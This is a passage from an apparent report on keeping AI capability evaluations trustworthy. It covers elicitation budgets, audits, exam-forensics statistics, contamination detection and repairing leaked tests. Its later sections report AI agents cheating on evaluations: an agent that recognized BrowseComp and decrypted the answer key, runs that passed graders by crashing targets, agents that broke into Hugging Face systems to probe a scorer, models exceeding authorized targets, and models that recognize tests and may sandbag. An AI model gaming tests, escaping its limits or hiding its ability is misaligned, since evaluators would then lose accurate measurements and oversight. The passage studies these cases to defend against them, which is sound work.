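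The most systematic recent evidence on elicitation comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They ran every task ten times per model, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for the gain from HealthBench's larger budget, which is in the test's own points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added.

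| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
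| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. The cyber results are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In a longer simulated attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Those scores understate what the models could do with a larger token budget. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old limit may increasingly understate what new models can do.

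On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Giving a model this feedback is realistic in a cyber test, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks for a result, so a biology test with instant feedback could overstate the danger.

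The software around a model can affect its score even more than its token budget does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which scores on some agent tasks varied much more with elicitation than with model version.

These gaps don't show that anyone wanted a low score. Thorough elicitation is slow and expensive, and evaluators with no stake in the result also do less of it than they could. In one study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software for two of the models and did less for the others, so it treats its results as lower bounds. A model can also lower its score by sandbagging without the developer knowing. Outsiders who see only a low score can't tell whether the developer ran out of time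 or chose to stop trying to raise it.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations that use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Companies that sign the more specific Code of Practice agree to elicit a model's abilities as well as realistic attackers could, for example by adjusting computing budgets, adding tools and retraining the model. The Code doesn't set a number of attempts or a token budget, either of which would soon be out of date.

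Companies' own frameworks leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for its promise to match attackers' efforts. The company had committed to retraining its models, connecting them to useful tools and allowing for the resources an attacker might have. The framework lost marks for not stating what resources it assumed or how much computing power the company would use for retraining. Without these details, two companies could make the same promise and put in very different amounts of effort.

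McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of token budgets instead of at a single limit. Readers could then see whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. A rule requiring this would be easier to check than a general promise to test thoroughly.

### Comparing the remedies

Disclosing who paid for a test and who can see it takes little effort. FrontierMath's page now carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and access, and Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about such terms before they start work. One FrontierMath contributor guessed that OpenAI was the sponsor and drafted an email to withdraw, but never sent it. Others might have withdrawn if they had known. Readers who know about these terms can treat a score with caution, but they still can't tell how far off it is.

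*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* also recommends a written agreement on every permitted use of a test, including comparing unfinished models. Outsiders would find a written promise as hard to monitor as a verbal one, but it would be easier to enforce if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

Outside testing can stop the developer from choosing which result to publish, provided the evaluator doesn't need permission to publish. Hosted testing can also keep the questions secret. But outsiders often have less money, time and knowledge of the model, so their elicitation may be weaker. A commenter on the FrontierMath affair defended OpenAI's access on these grounds, noting that the company had spent about $400,000 on another benchmark, or two to three times a researcher's salary at Epoch. As a compromise, the developer could tune its model and tools on practice tasks, and the evaluator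 could then run the same setup on held-out ones.

The practice of registering test plans comes from medicine, where researchers publish a trial's main outcome and methods before it starts. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but one would expect a drop if researchers could no longer pick a favourable outcome afterwards.

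Before a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer could register a plan that lists the model version, the sample of items, the number of attempts, the token budget, the treatment of refusals and the threshold. It would promise to publish every run. In the example with ten samples, it would then have to report all ten, and their average would probably be close to the true 50%. But a developer could run the test privately first and register only a plan under which it expects the model to pass. Registration also can't improve a plan with weak elicitation, although outside experts could object before the test begins.

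An independent auditor with access to the developer's records could close some of these gaps by searching the training data for test items, counting the unpublished runs and checking that the company released the version it tested. Such an audit would be more intrusive than the other remedies, but it is the only one that could directly check whether a developer kept a promise like OpenAI's not to train on FrontierMath.

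Who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer would face similar pressure when a model scores close to a release threshold.

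## Detecting a leak and repairing the test

An auditor with access to a developer's training data can search it for test items. Most evaluators don't have that access, so they have to infer a leak from the model's answers. Exam boards have the same problem with human candidates, and their methods for solving it are called exam forensics.

### Fast answers, shared mistakes and stolen questions online

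Computerized exams record how long a candidate spends on each question. Most people need about half a minute just to read a 150-word case description, so someone who gets several such questions right in ten seconds each has probably seen them before. Examiners look for answers that are both fast and right, because candidates who are running out of time also answer quickly, but they are guessing and mostly get the questions wrong.

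Chen, Lu and Moustaki combine the two signs in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019). They estimate each candidate's ability and speed, and each question's difficulty and usual answering time, then look for a group of candidates who do better and answer faster than expected on one group of questions. Suppose a candidate normally has a 40% chance of solving a question and needs 60 seconds. If advance knowledge multiplies the odds of a right answer by seven and halves the time, the candidate has an 82% chance and needs 30 seconds.

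Unlike most earlier methods, this one doesn't need a list of questions known to be safe. In simulations, adding response times made detection more accurate. But the method assumes that everyone in the suspicious group knows all the leaked questions, and that nothing except advance knowledge explains the pattern. Candidates who have worked in the specialty those questions cover could look like cheats. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the basic assumptions on an earlier exam that didn't leak.

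Response times are less useful for AI models because they depend on the hardware and how busy it is. The closest equivalent is probably the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. A right answer to a very hard question after two lines of reasoning would deserve a closer look.

Answer-similarity indices compare pairs of candidates. Shared wrong answers are better evidence than shared right answers, because two strong candidates will share many right answers just by knowing the material. Suppose two people miss the same 20 four-option questions, and the three wrong options are equally popular. By chance, they would pick the same wrong option about seven times, and the probability of 18 or more matches is about one in 4.4 million. But an exam with 10,000 candidates has about 50 million pairs. If every pair had 20 missed questions in common, about 11 innocent pairs would match that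 closely by luck. Examiners therefore need stronger evidence when they search a whole exam than when they compare two people who sat side by side. They also need to know how popular each wrong option is, since two people who took the same bad course may honestly make the same mistakes.

These indices would raise many false alarms with AI models, because the models are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Mistakes in the answer key provide better evidence of a leak. A model that repeats several of them has probably seen the key, unless the mistakes are common ones.

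Exam boards also search forums and file-sharing sites for their questions. A posted question is direct proof of a leak, and may show when it happened and who was responsible. These searches miss anything shared in private chats. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to be careful, because typing a secret question into a search engine sends it to another company. It is safer to search for a few harmless words, or to download likely pages and compare them with the test offline.

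Statistics on the questions themselves can also reveal a leak. In *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016) simulated leaks by taking exam data and changing some candidates' answers to a few questions to correct ones. Those questions became worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, because some weak candidates now got them right. The answers to them also became more closely linked than ability could explain, because anyone who knew one leaked question knew the others. When 10% of candidates knew 11 of the 80 questions, a combined index caught all 11 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, or three or four questions. It did not reliably detect leaks that reached fewer than 5% of candidates. An AI evaluator would struggle to use this method, because a test may have only 20 models to compare instead of thousands of people.

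### The person-fit statistic lz

Person-fit statistics check whether one candidate's right and wrong answers make sense together. The best known, lz, starts with the candidate's chance *p* of solving each question, which examiners estimate from the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. The log-likelihood *l* is the sum of ln *p* for every right answer and ln(1 − *p*) for every wrong one. An unlikely answer makes it much more negative. To get lz, examiners subtract the expected value of *l* and divide by its standard deviation:

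lz = (*l* − E[*l*]) / SD[*l*]

The expected value is the sum of *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) over all the questions. The variance, whose square root is the standard deviation, is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]².

In this example, two candidates of the same ability each solve three of six questions. Candidate A solves the easy ones and candidate B solves the hard ones.

| Chance of a right answer | Candidate A | Adds to *l* | Candidate B | Adds to *l* |
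|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | −0.105 | Wrong | −2.303 |
| 80% | Right | −0.223 | Wrong | −1.609 |
| 70% | Right | −0.357 | Wrong | −1.204 |
| 30% | Wrong | −0.357 | Right | −1.204 |
| 20% | Wrong | −0.223 | Right | −1.609 |
| 10% | Wrong | −0.105 | Right | −2.303 |
| Total | | −1.370 | | −10.232 |

For these six questions the expected value is −2.873 and the standard deviation is 1.336. Candidate A's lz is therefore (−1.370 + 2.873)/1.336 = 1.12, and candidate B's is (−10.232 + 2.873)/1.336 = −5.51.

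Examiners who accept a 5% false alarm rate usually flag anyone whose lz is below −1.645. Much milder patterns than B's can fall below that cutoff. Someone who answers like A but misses the easiest question and solves the hardest has an lz of −2.16. About 5% of honest candidates would score that low, based on all 64 possible answer patterns. The normal curve gives only 1.5%, but it is inaccurate for a test with just six questions.

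Examiners estimate ability from the same answers they are checking. The estimate shifts to fit those answers, so odd patterns look more normal than they are. Tom Snijders worked out a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026) derives it more simply in *Simplicity Above Elegance*. It divides by a smaller standard deviation that leaves out the variation absorbed by the ability estimate. The correction makes no difference in the six-question example, because the easy and hard questions balance. But suppose a candidate has chances of 90%, 80% and 70% on equal numbers of questions in a long test. Under the simplest response model, Sinharay's formula gives a standard deviation only 36% as large as the uncorrected one. Without the correction, an honest candidate would almost never fall below −1.645, and neither would many cheats. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* offers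 corrections that also allow for short tests, and these kept false alarms under control in simulations.

The person-fit statistic lz can miss cheating even when a candidate's exact ability is known. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, simulated fairly weak candidates on a 121-question test and marked 36 randomly chosen answers as correct, as if those questions had leaked. With a false alarm rate of about 5%, lz caught 95.88% of the cheats when the questions ranged from very easy to very hard. On an easier test it caught 1.34%, so it flagged cheats less often than honest candidates. A leaked answer lowers lz only on a question the candidate would probably have missed. On easy questions, extra right answers make the pattern look more normal.

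The method also depends on the right statistical model of how people answer. According to *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, the wrong model can greatly increase false alarms at some levels of ability. This makes lz risky to use on AI systems. A language model may solve an expert chemistry problem and then miscount the atoms in a simple formula, which would look like cheating if the evaluator had measured the questions' difficulty on people. The evaluator could measure difficulty on clean AI models instead, but those may have different strengths from the model under suspicion.

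### The 2024 medical licensing case

Doctors who trained abroad have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise in the US. On 31 January 2024, weeks before that year's hospital placements, the organization behind the exam reported anomalous results among a group of examinees associated with Nepal and invalidated their scores. NRMP (2024), the body that matches doctors with hospital training posts, wrote that these examinees would have to take further exams to verify their results.

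One of the doctors, Latika Giri, asked a federal court to restore the scores while she challenged the decision, which affected 832 medical graduates according to MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*. Judge Christopher Cooper refused her request on 23 February, mainly because of the risk to the public if unqualified doctors treated patients. Giri and another doctor, Swechha Shrestha, argued that the National Board of Medical Examiners had thrown out their scores because of their ethnicity and national origin. Cooper dismissed the case in January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), he ruled that the two had given up their claims by signing release forms and had not stated a valid discrimination claim in any case.

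Neither ruling found that a particular doctor had cheated, and the case never reached a trial where experts could argue over the statistics. The case is therefore better evidence that an exam board can defend cancelling scores than that its forensic methods were accurate.

The dispute over national origin reflects a difficulty with these methods. Suppose a statistical check catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates. Among 100,000 candidates of whom 100 cheated, the check flags 80 cheats and 999 honest people. In a group of 1,000 where half cheated, it flags 400 cheats and only five honest people. Examiners therefore have a good statistical reason to focus on a group they already suspect. But honest members of that group then face checks that other candidates don't, and they can reasonably call this unfair.

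A new exam lets honest candidates clear themselves, although they may lose a training place while they wait. Retesting an AI model on new items is much easier to justify, since it mainly takes computing time and the work of writing the items.

### Looking for traces of a test in a model

A canary probe can show that a marked file got into the training data, but evaluators can also look for traces of the questions themselves. In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a method that relies on the order of the questions. Many tests list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100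 chance of scoring highest.

Oren and colleagues could detect tests of 1,000 examples that appeared only a few times in the training data of models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters. The method fails if a developer shuffles the questions before training, or if only single items leak. It gives false alarms if the published order follows a pattern, such as easy questions first. It also needs the probabilities of individual words, which many commercial services hide. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, point out that methods for finding contamination after the fact tend either to need access to these probabilities or to miss items added during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

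Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on equivalent ones. A model does worse on reworded questions if it memorized the text, and on questions with changed numbers if it memorized the answers. New questions that test the same skill can reveal that a developer tuned a model too closely to the test. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of memorization.

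Rewording alone is a weak check. Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model with 13 billion parameters could match GPT-4 on some tests after training on reworded versions of the questions. The usual filters, which look for matching text, had missed the overlap. Newly written questions are more reliable, but as with the holdout comparison, both sets have to be equally hard. For a weapons-related biology test, an expert may need several hours to write and check each new question.

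Evaluators can watermark a test in advance so that they can later detect whether a model has trained on it. A secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", in a way that changes with the preceding words. A language model then rewrites each question, favouring green words. Another model that trains on the rewritten questions picks up a slight preference for the green words. If an evaluator checks 2,000 separate word choices, a model that hasn't trained on the questions should pick about 1,000 green words, and its chance of picking 1,080 or more is about 1 in 5,300.

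Tom Sander and colleagues tested watermarking in 2025 on models with a billion parameters. When contamination raised the score on one test by five percentage points, a clean model would produce evidence that strong only about once in 1,000 times. Watermarking can miss smaller effects, and paraphrasing the questions can remove most of the green words. Rewriting a technical question to add the watermark may also change its meaning, so experts have to check every item again.

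Membership inference, which checks whether a particular question is unusually predictable to a model, requires none of these preparations but works poorly on large language models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes this partly to training methods, because models are often trained on each text only once. Some earlier successes came from comparing old documents in the training data with newer ones outside it, so the method may have detected only the difference in age.

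Planted text is easier to find. Panda and colleagues added 1,000 short samples to training data of 36 million tokens. Each sample ended in a token chosen to be unlikely at that point, such as one that was rare in the data. On a model with half a billion parameters, their method caught 49.6% of the planted samples at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design that used random endings. The method needed the model's word probabilities, and they tested it on small models during fine-tuning, so it may work less well on a large commercial model.

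### Planted items

To detect a leak with DyePack, the organizer adds questions with randomly chosen official answers, most of them wrong, and leaves these questions out of the score. A model that gives those official answers has probably trained on the test.

In the simplest version, the organizer plants eight multiple-choice questions with ten options each and draws every marked answer at random. A model that never saw them matches each marked answer with probability 1/10. This is true even if the model always picks the first option when unsure, because the draw doesn't depend on the model's habits. The chance of exactly *i* matches is

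C(8, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(8 − *i*)

where C(8, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the eight questions. Four matches have a chance of 0.459%, five of 0.041%, and six or more of about 0.002%, so the total chance of four or more is about 0.50%.

| Matches | Chance that a clean model gets at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.50% |
| 5 | 0.043% |

The organizer should set the threshold before looking at the results, and set it higher when more models are tested. Among 200 clean models, about one would match four or more by luck. Requiring five matches would cut the chance of falsely accusing any of them to about 8%.

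Cheng and colleagues plant groups of questions instead of single ones. All the questions in a group contain the same short phrase and have the same marked answer. The evaluator checks which answer the model gives most often in each group, and so can detect that the model has seen the planted questions even if it doesn't give the marked answer to some of them.

The experiments used five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. One pass of training on a set of exam questions raised one model's accuracy from 16.1% to 47.5%. On two multiple-choice tests with eight groups, the models trained on the planted questions matched seven or eight marked answers, while the clean models matched none or one. On open-ended tasks, where the marked answers were particular opening phrases, one contaminated model matched only four of eight, although the others matched all eight.

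The formula limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the method will catch a contaminated model. In the main experiments, the models trained directly on the test, whereas a commercial model might see one copy among trillions of words. A strong model might also learn a planted answer, work out that it is wrong and give the right one. Developers can delete planted questions if they recognize them. The organizer has to plant the questions before the test leaks, so the method can't help with older tests.

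### Marked copies

An organizer can find the source of a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose there are 50 recipients and 20 places in the test where either of two words would do, such as "begin" or "start" in one question and "large" or "big" in another. For each recipient, the organizer picks one of the two words at random in each place. If a copy appears online and matches one recipient's in all 20 places, the chance that any of the other 49 also matches is about 1 in 21,000.

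Two recipients who compare copies can find the marks that differ between them, which will be about ten of the 20. If they choose between the two words at random in each of those places, the leaked copy will match each of theirs in about 15 of the 20 places. An innocent recipient's copy will match the leaked one in ten places on average, but has a 2% chance of matching in 15 or more. With 48 innocent recipients, about one will look as guilty as the two leakers.

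More marks can solve this if the group is small. With 200 marks, each of the two leakers matches in about 150 places and innocent recipients in about 100, with little variation. But if 20 people mix their copies, each matches in only about 105 places, which the organizer can't reliably tell from 100. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos designed codes whose length grows with the square of the number of leakers, and proved that no code's length can grow more slowly. A code that catches 20 leakers needs about 100 times as many marks as one that catches two, and a written test soon runs out of interchangeable words to use as marks.

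These codes also assume that leakers can change only the marks they find. Someone who rewords every question can remove marks without finding them. The organizer could instead mark the content itself, for example by planting different wrong answers in each recipient's copy, but this would leave more wrong answers in circulation. A marked copy also identifies only whose file leaked, and someone else may have leaked it.

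### Repairing the test

Suppose an evaluator suspects that part of the earlier 200-item test has leaked. A model scored 46% on it, just above the 45% threshold for extra safeguards. A sensible repair has six steps:

1. **Confirm the leak.** The evaluator stops sending out the test, saves the logs and checks the suspicion with a method that has different weaknesses. If planted items suggest a leak, for instance, new questions of equal difficulty can show whether it raised the score.
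2. **Estimate its size.** If a share *f* of the items leaked and the model solved all of those, a score of *s* implies a true score of (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). With 10% leaked, 46% becomes 40%. If the evaluator knows only that between 5% and 15% leaked, the true score is somewhere between 36% and 43%, before allowing for chance.
3. **Remove the leaked items.** The evidence for removing an item shouldn't come from the answers of the model being scored. If a clean model solves 80 of the 200 items and the evaluator drops 20 because it solved them "suspiciously" well, its score falls from 40% to 33%.
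4. **Rescore.** The evaluator recalculates the results of every model that took the test, including older ones that serve as a baseline for new releases.
5. **Replace the items.** New items have to match the old ones in subject and difficulty. The evaluator can keep some leaked items in the test without scoring them, because a later model that does much better on them than on the new ones has probably seen them.
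6. **Disclose.** The evaluator publishes the date of the leak, the number of items, and the old and new scores, as Anthropic did when it corrected a model's result on BrowseComp. It can describe hazardous items in general terms and give details only to people who need them.

In simulations of exams, *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* found that removing suspicious items significantly improved estimates of candidates' ability. The paper suggests that candidates whose estimates change a lot as a result may need a retest.

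Removing items from a dangerous capability evaluation usually lowers the score, which could release a developer from its promised safeguards. Exam boards don't face this risk when they remove items. Until a retest is complete, it would be safer to publish the scores with and without the removed items and base safeguards on the higher one.

### When a test is beyond repair

Some tests have too many problems to repair. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had created in 2024, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI tracks coding progress as part of its framework for judging severe risks, so errors in such tests can affect safety decisions.

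SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug in one of 12 public software projects. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and automated checks then test whether the bug is gone. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some checks rejected correct solutions and that models had been trained on some of the solutions.

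OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks required particular details that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the checks tested features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had various faults. The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because they were hard to solve. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the whole test, so a model without inside knowledge that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

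The evidence of leaked items came partly from these faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that its description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the software version that introduced the setting. A faulty item can therefore work like an item planted to detect leaks, because a model that passes it has either made a lucky guess or seen the solution.

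OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models: a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the solutions and could use up to 15 turns per problem to get the questioned model to recall them. A judge model looked for details that the questioned model couldn't have got from the conversation. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced exact details of some problems or solutions.

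This is convincing evidence that some items leaked, but it doesn't show how many. OpenAI didn't report what share of the problems had leaked to each model. It also didn't report a false alarm rate, which it could have measured by asking the same questions about bugs fixed after the models were trained. The models may also have learned the fixes from the software projects themselves without seeing the test, which would still give them an unfair advantage on those problems.

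Faulty checks make a model's score too low, while leaked solutions inflate the score of any model that trained on them. OpenAI could have removed the 82 problems with faulty checks, but it published no comparable list of leaked problems, and all 500 came from public code that developers commonly train on. Abandoning the test was therefore reasonable. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the time being. Its probes found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

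## AI systems that obtain the answers or hide their ability

The models that recited SWE-bench Verified solutions had learned them in training. A model that can search the web and run code can also find answers during a test, and a model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability. Evaluators therefore need precautions for the model being tested, similar to those they would take with a contractor who has access to the files.

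*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds of cheating that CAISI found in its old transcripts. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that reveals the solution. This happened in at least 0.3% of runs on one set of cyber challenges. In "grader gaming", a model passes the automated scoring without doing the intended task. On another cyber test, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because the model crashed the target instead of exploiting the flaw it was supposed to use.

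### The BrowseComp case

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find online, so a model needs web access to take it. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers had come from material about the benchmark. In nine cases the model came across answers that people had posted online. In the other two, mentioned earlier, it worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

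The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in one case the model used about 30 million tokens on ordinary searches in twelve languages. The question was so specific that the model then began to treat it as a possible test item and went through a list of known benchmarks. It checked one of the two recovered answers with a normal web search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed. In four cases the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and gave no usable response, so searching for the benchmark can lower a score as well as raise it.

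The 11 answers, covering 0.87% of the questions, came from a multi-agent run, in which one copy of the model assigns work to others. With a single agent the rate was 0.24%, or three questions. More agents probably make more searches and so have more chances to find a leaked answer. But there were only 14 cases in total, and if the true rates were equal and the runs independent, they would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

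OpenAI, which created BrowseComp, had encrypted the questions and answers but published the key, which was the test's canary string, in the same file. Like the published passwords that Jacovi and colleagues recommend, this keeps out crawlers but not an agent that can read the instructions and write a short program.

flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that this was hardly code-breaking, and criticizes Anthropic for not mentioning that the key was in the same file. The post also notes that login requirements, which are real access controls, stopped six attempts. The objection is right about the encryption, and evaluators should note which barriers held. It matters less for what happened before the model found the file, since nobody had told the model which test it was taking, or that it was taking one.

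Anthropic doesn't regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That seems a fair judgment of the model, but the score still needed correcting. Copying an answer from the key isn't evidence of skill at web research, whether or not a rule forbade it.

### Correcting the score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic corrected the multi-agent score by blocking the leaked sources and rerunning the 11 questions. The model got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have given 85.94%. Anthropic used that stricter rule for the single-agent run, where it marked the three flagged answers wrong without a rerun and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Comparing the two corrected scores therefore slightly favours the multi-agent setup.

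Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, reports that only five of the model's 11 flagged answers were still right after a rerun. Both models did worse on their flagged questions than on the whole test, which suggests that they mostly found leaked answers when a question was hard. Assuming that a model would have solved its flagged questions without the leaked answers would therefore overestimate its ability.

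Reading the transcript can establish that the model saw a leaked answer before it replied, and often whether it went looking for one, but not whether it would have succeeded without the leak. Blocking a site prevents the model from using that copy, but not copies that nobody has found yet. A rerun with the leaks removed is better evidence of ability, though the result of one attempt is partly luck. Luck has little effect on the overall score when only 11 questions out of 1,266 are rerun. On a test with 23 cyber tasks, rerunning a single task can change the score by more than four points, so the evaluator should rerun each affected task several times.

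Transcript review also misses cases. Anthropic's original check passed answers that an improved version later flagged. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that asking the model whether it cheated is no substitute for review. Models that had tried to cheat described what they did as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

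CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI reviewers and giving them the intended solution, so that they can spot successes achieved another way. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but can't check cases they never see. Clear rules also make it easier to tell a forbidden shortcut from a misunderstanding, and CAISI rewrote its rules for models. One old rule forbade looking up any further details about a software flaw, although human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study its flaws. The new rule allows downloading the source code but forbids looking up a ready-made attack.

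### Keeping answers and scoring code out of reach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had at first said they were trying to get the solutions. The difference matters for security because an evaluator who protects only the answer key may leave the scoring code and the records of earlier runs exposed.

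A safer design keeps all three on a separate machine that accepts the model's answer and sends nothing back. This is easy for written questions but harder for agent tasks, because the model has to work inside the system that the scorer inspects. CAISI suggests restoring any files used in scoring before the scorer runs, and adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. If a test's creators store its answers on a public platform, protecting the evaluator's own computers isn't enough, because the answers are only as safe as that platform.

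CAISI runs coding tests offline and lets models in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites. These limits can make a cyber test less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. The limits also work only if someone checks them, as the faulty setup at Irregular showed. Live monitoring can catch problems when the limits fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring system the company had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitor with hindsight.

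Evaluators can also avoid giving models impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and OpenAI considers those 198 a substantial cause of the agents' behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar fault in its cyber test that month, where some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what its agents did, since some misbehaved even with correct instructions, but it now checks that each task has a solution within the rules.

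Newer models may be better at staying within authorized limits. In a test that OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It would be unwise to relax a test's isolation because of this result.

### Recognizing a test

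Other models also seem to detect the kind of cues that led Claude Opus 4.6 to suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal signals, to study six models. The best probe for each model picked the test prompt out of a pair more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between test prompts and ordinary ones, although that difference could be as simple as tidier wording.

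Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this in about 29% of audit transcripts, according to *Overview*, a summary of its system card. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how tests could become less informative if an AI system can recognize them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new coding assistant is unsafe, and an unsafe one would plant a security flaw in 1% of its tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But if an unsafe assistant could recognize every test and behave well, the chance would stay at 50%. If it recognized 90% of the tests, only about 100 would still be informative, and the chance would fall to about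 27%.

Models that recognize a test don't necessarily act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on it were separate abilities. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, but the experiment found no evidence of sandbagging on a set of biology questions. This suggests that recognition affects tests of willingness more than tests of ability, though the result comes from only one model. Recognition can also prevent an assessment when its effect on behaviour is unproven. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

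### Underperforming when told to

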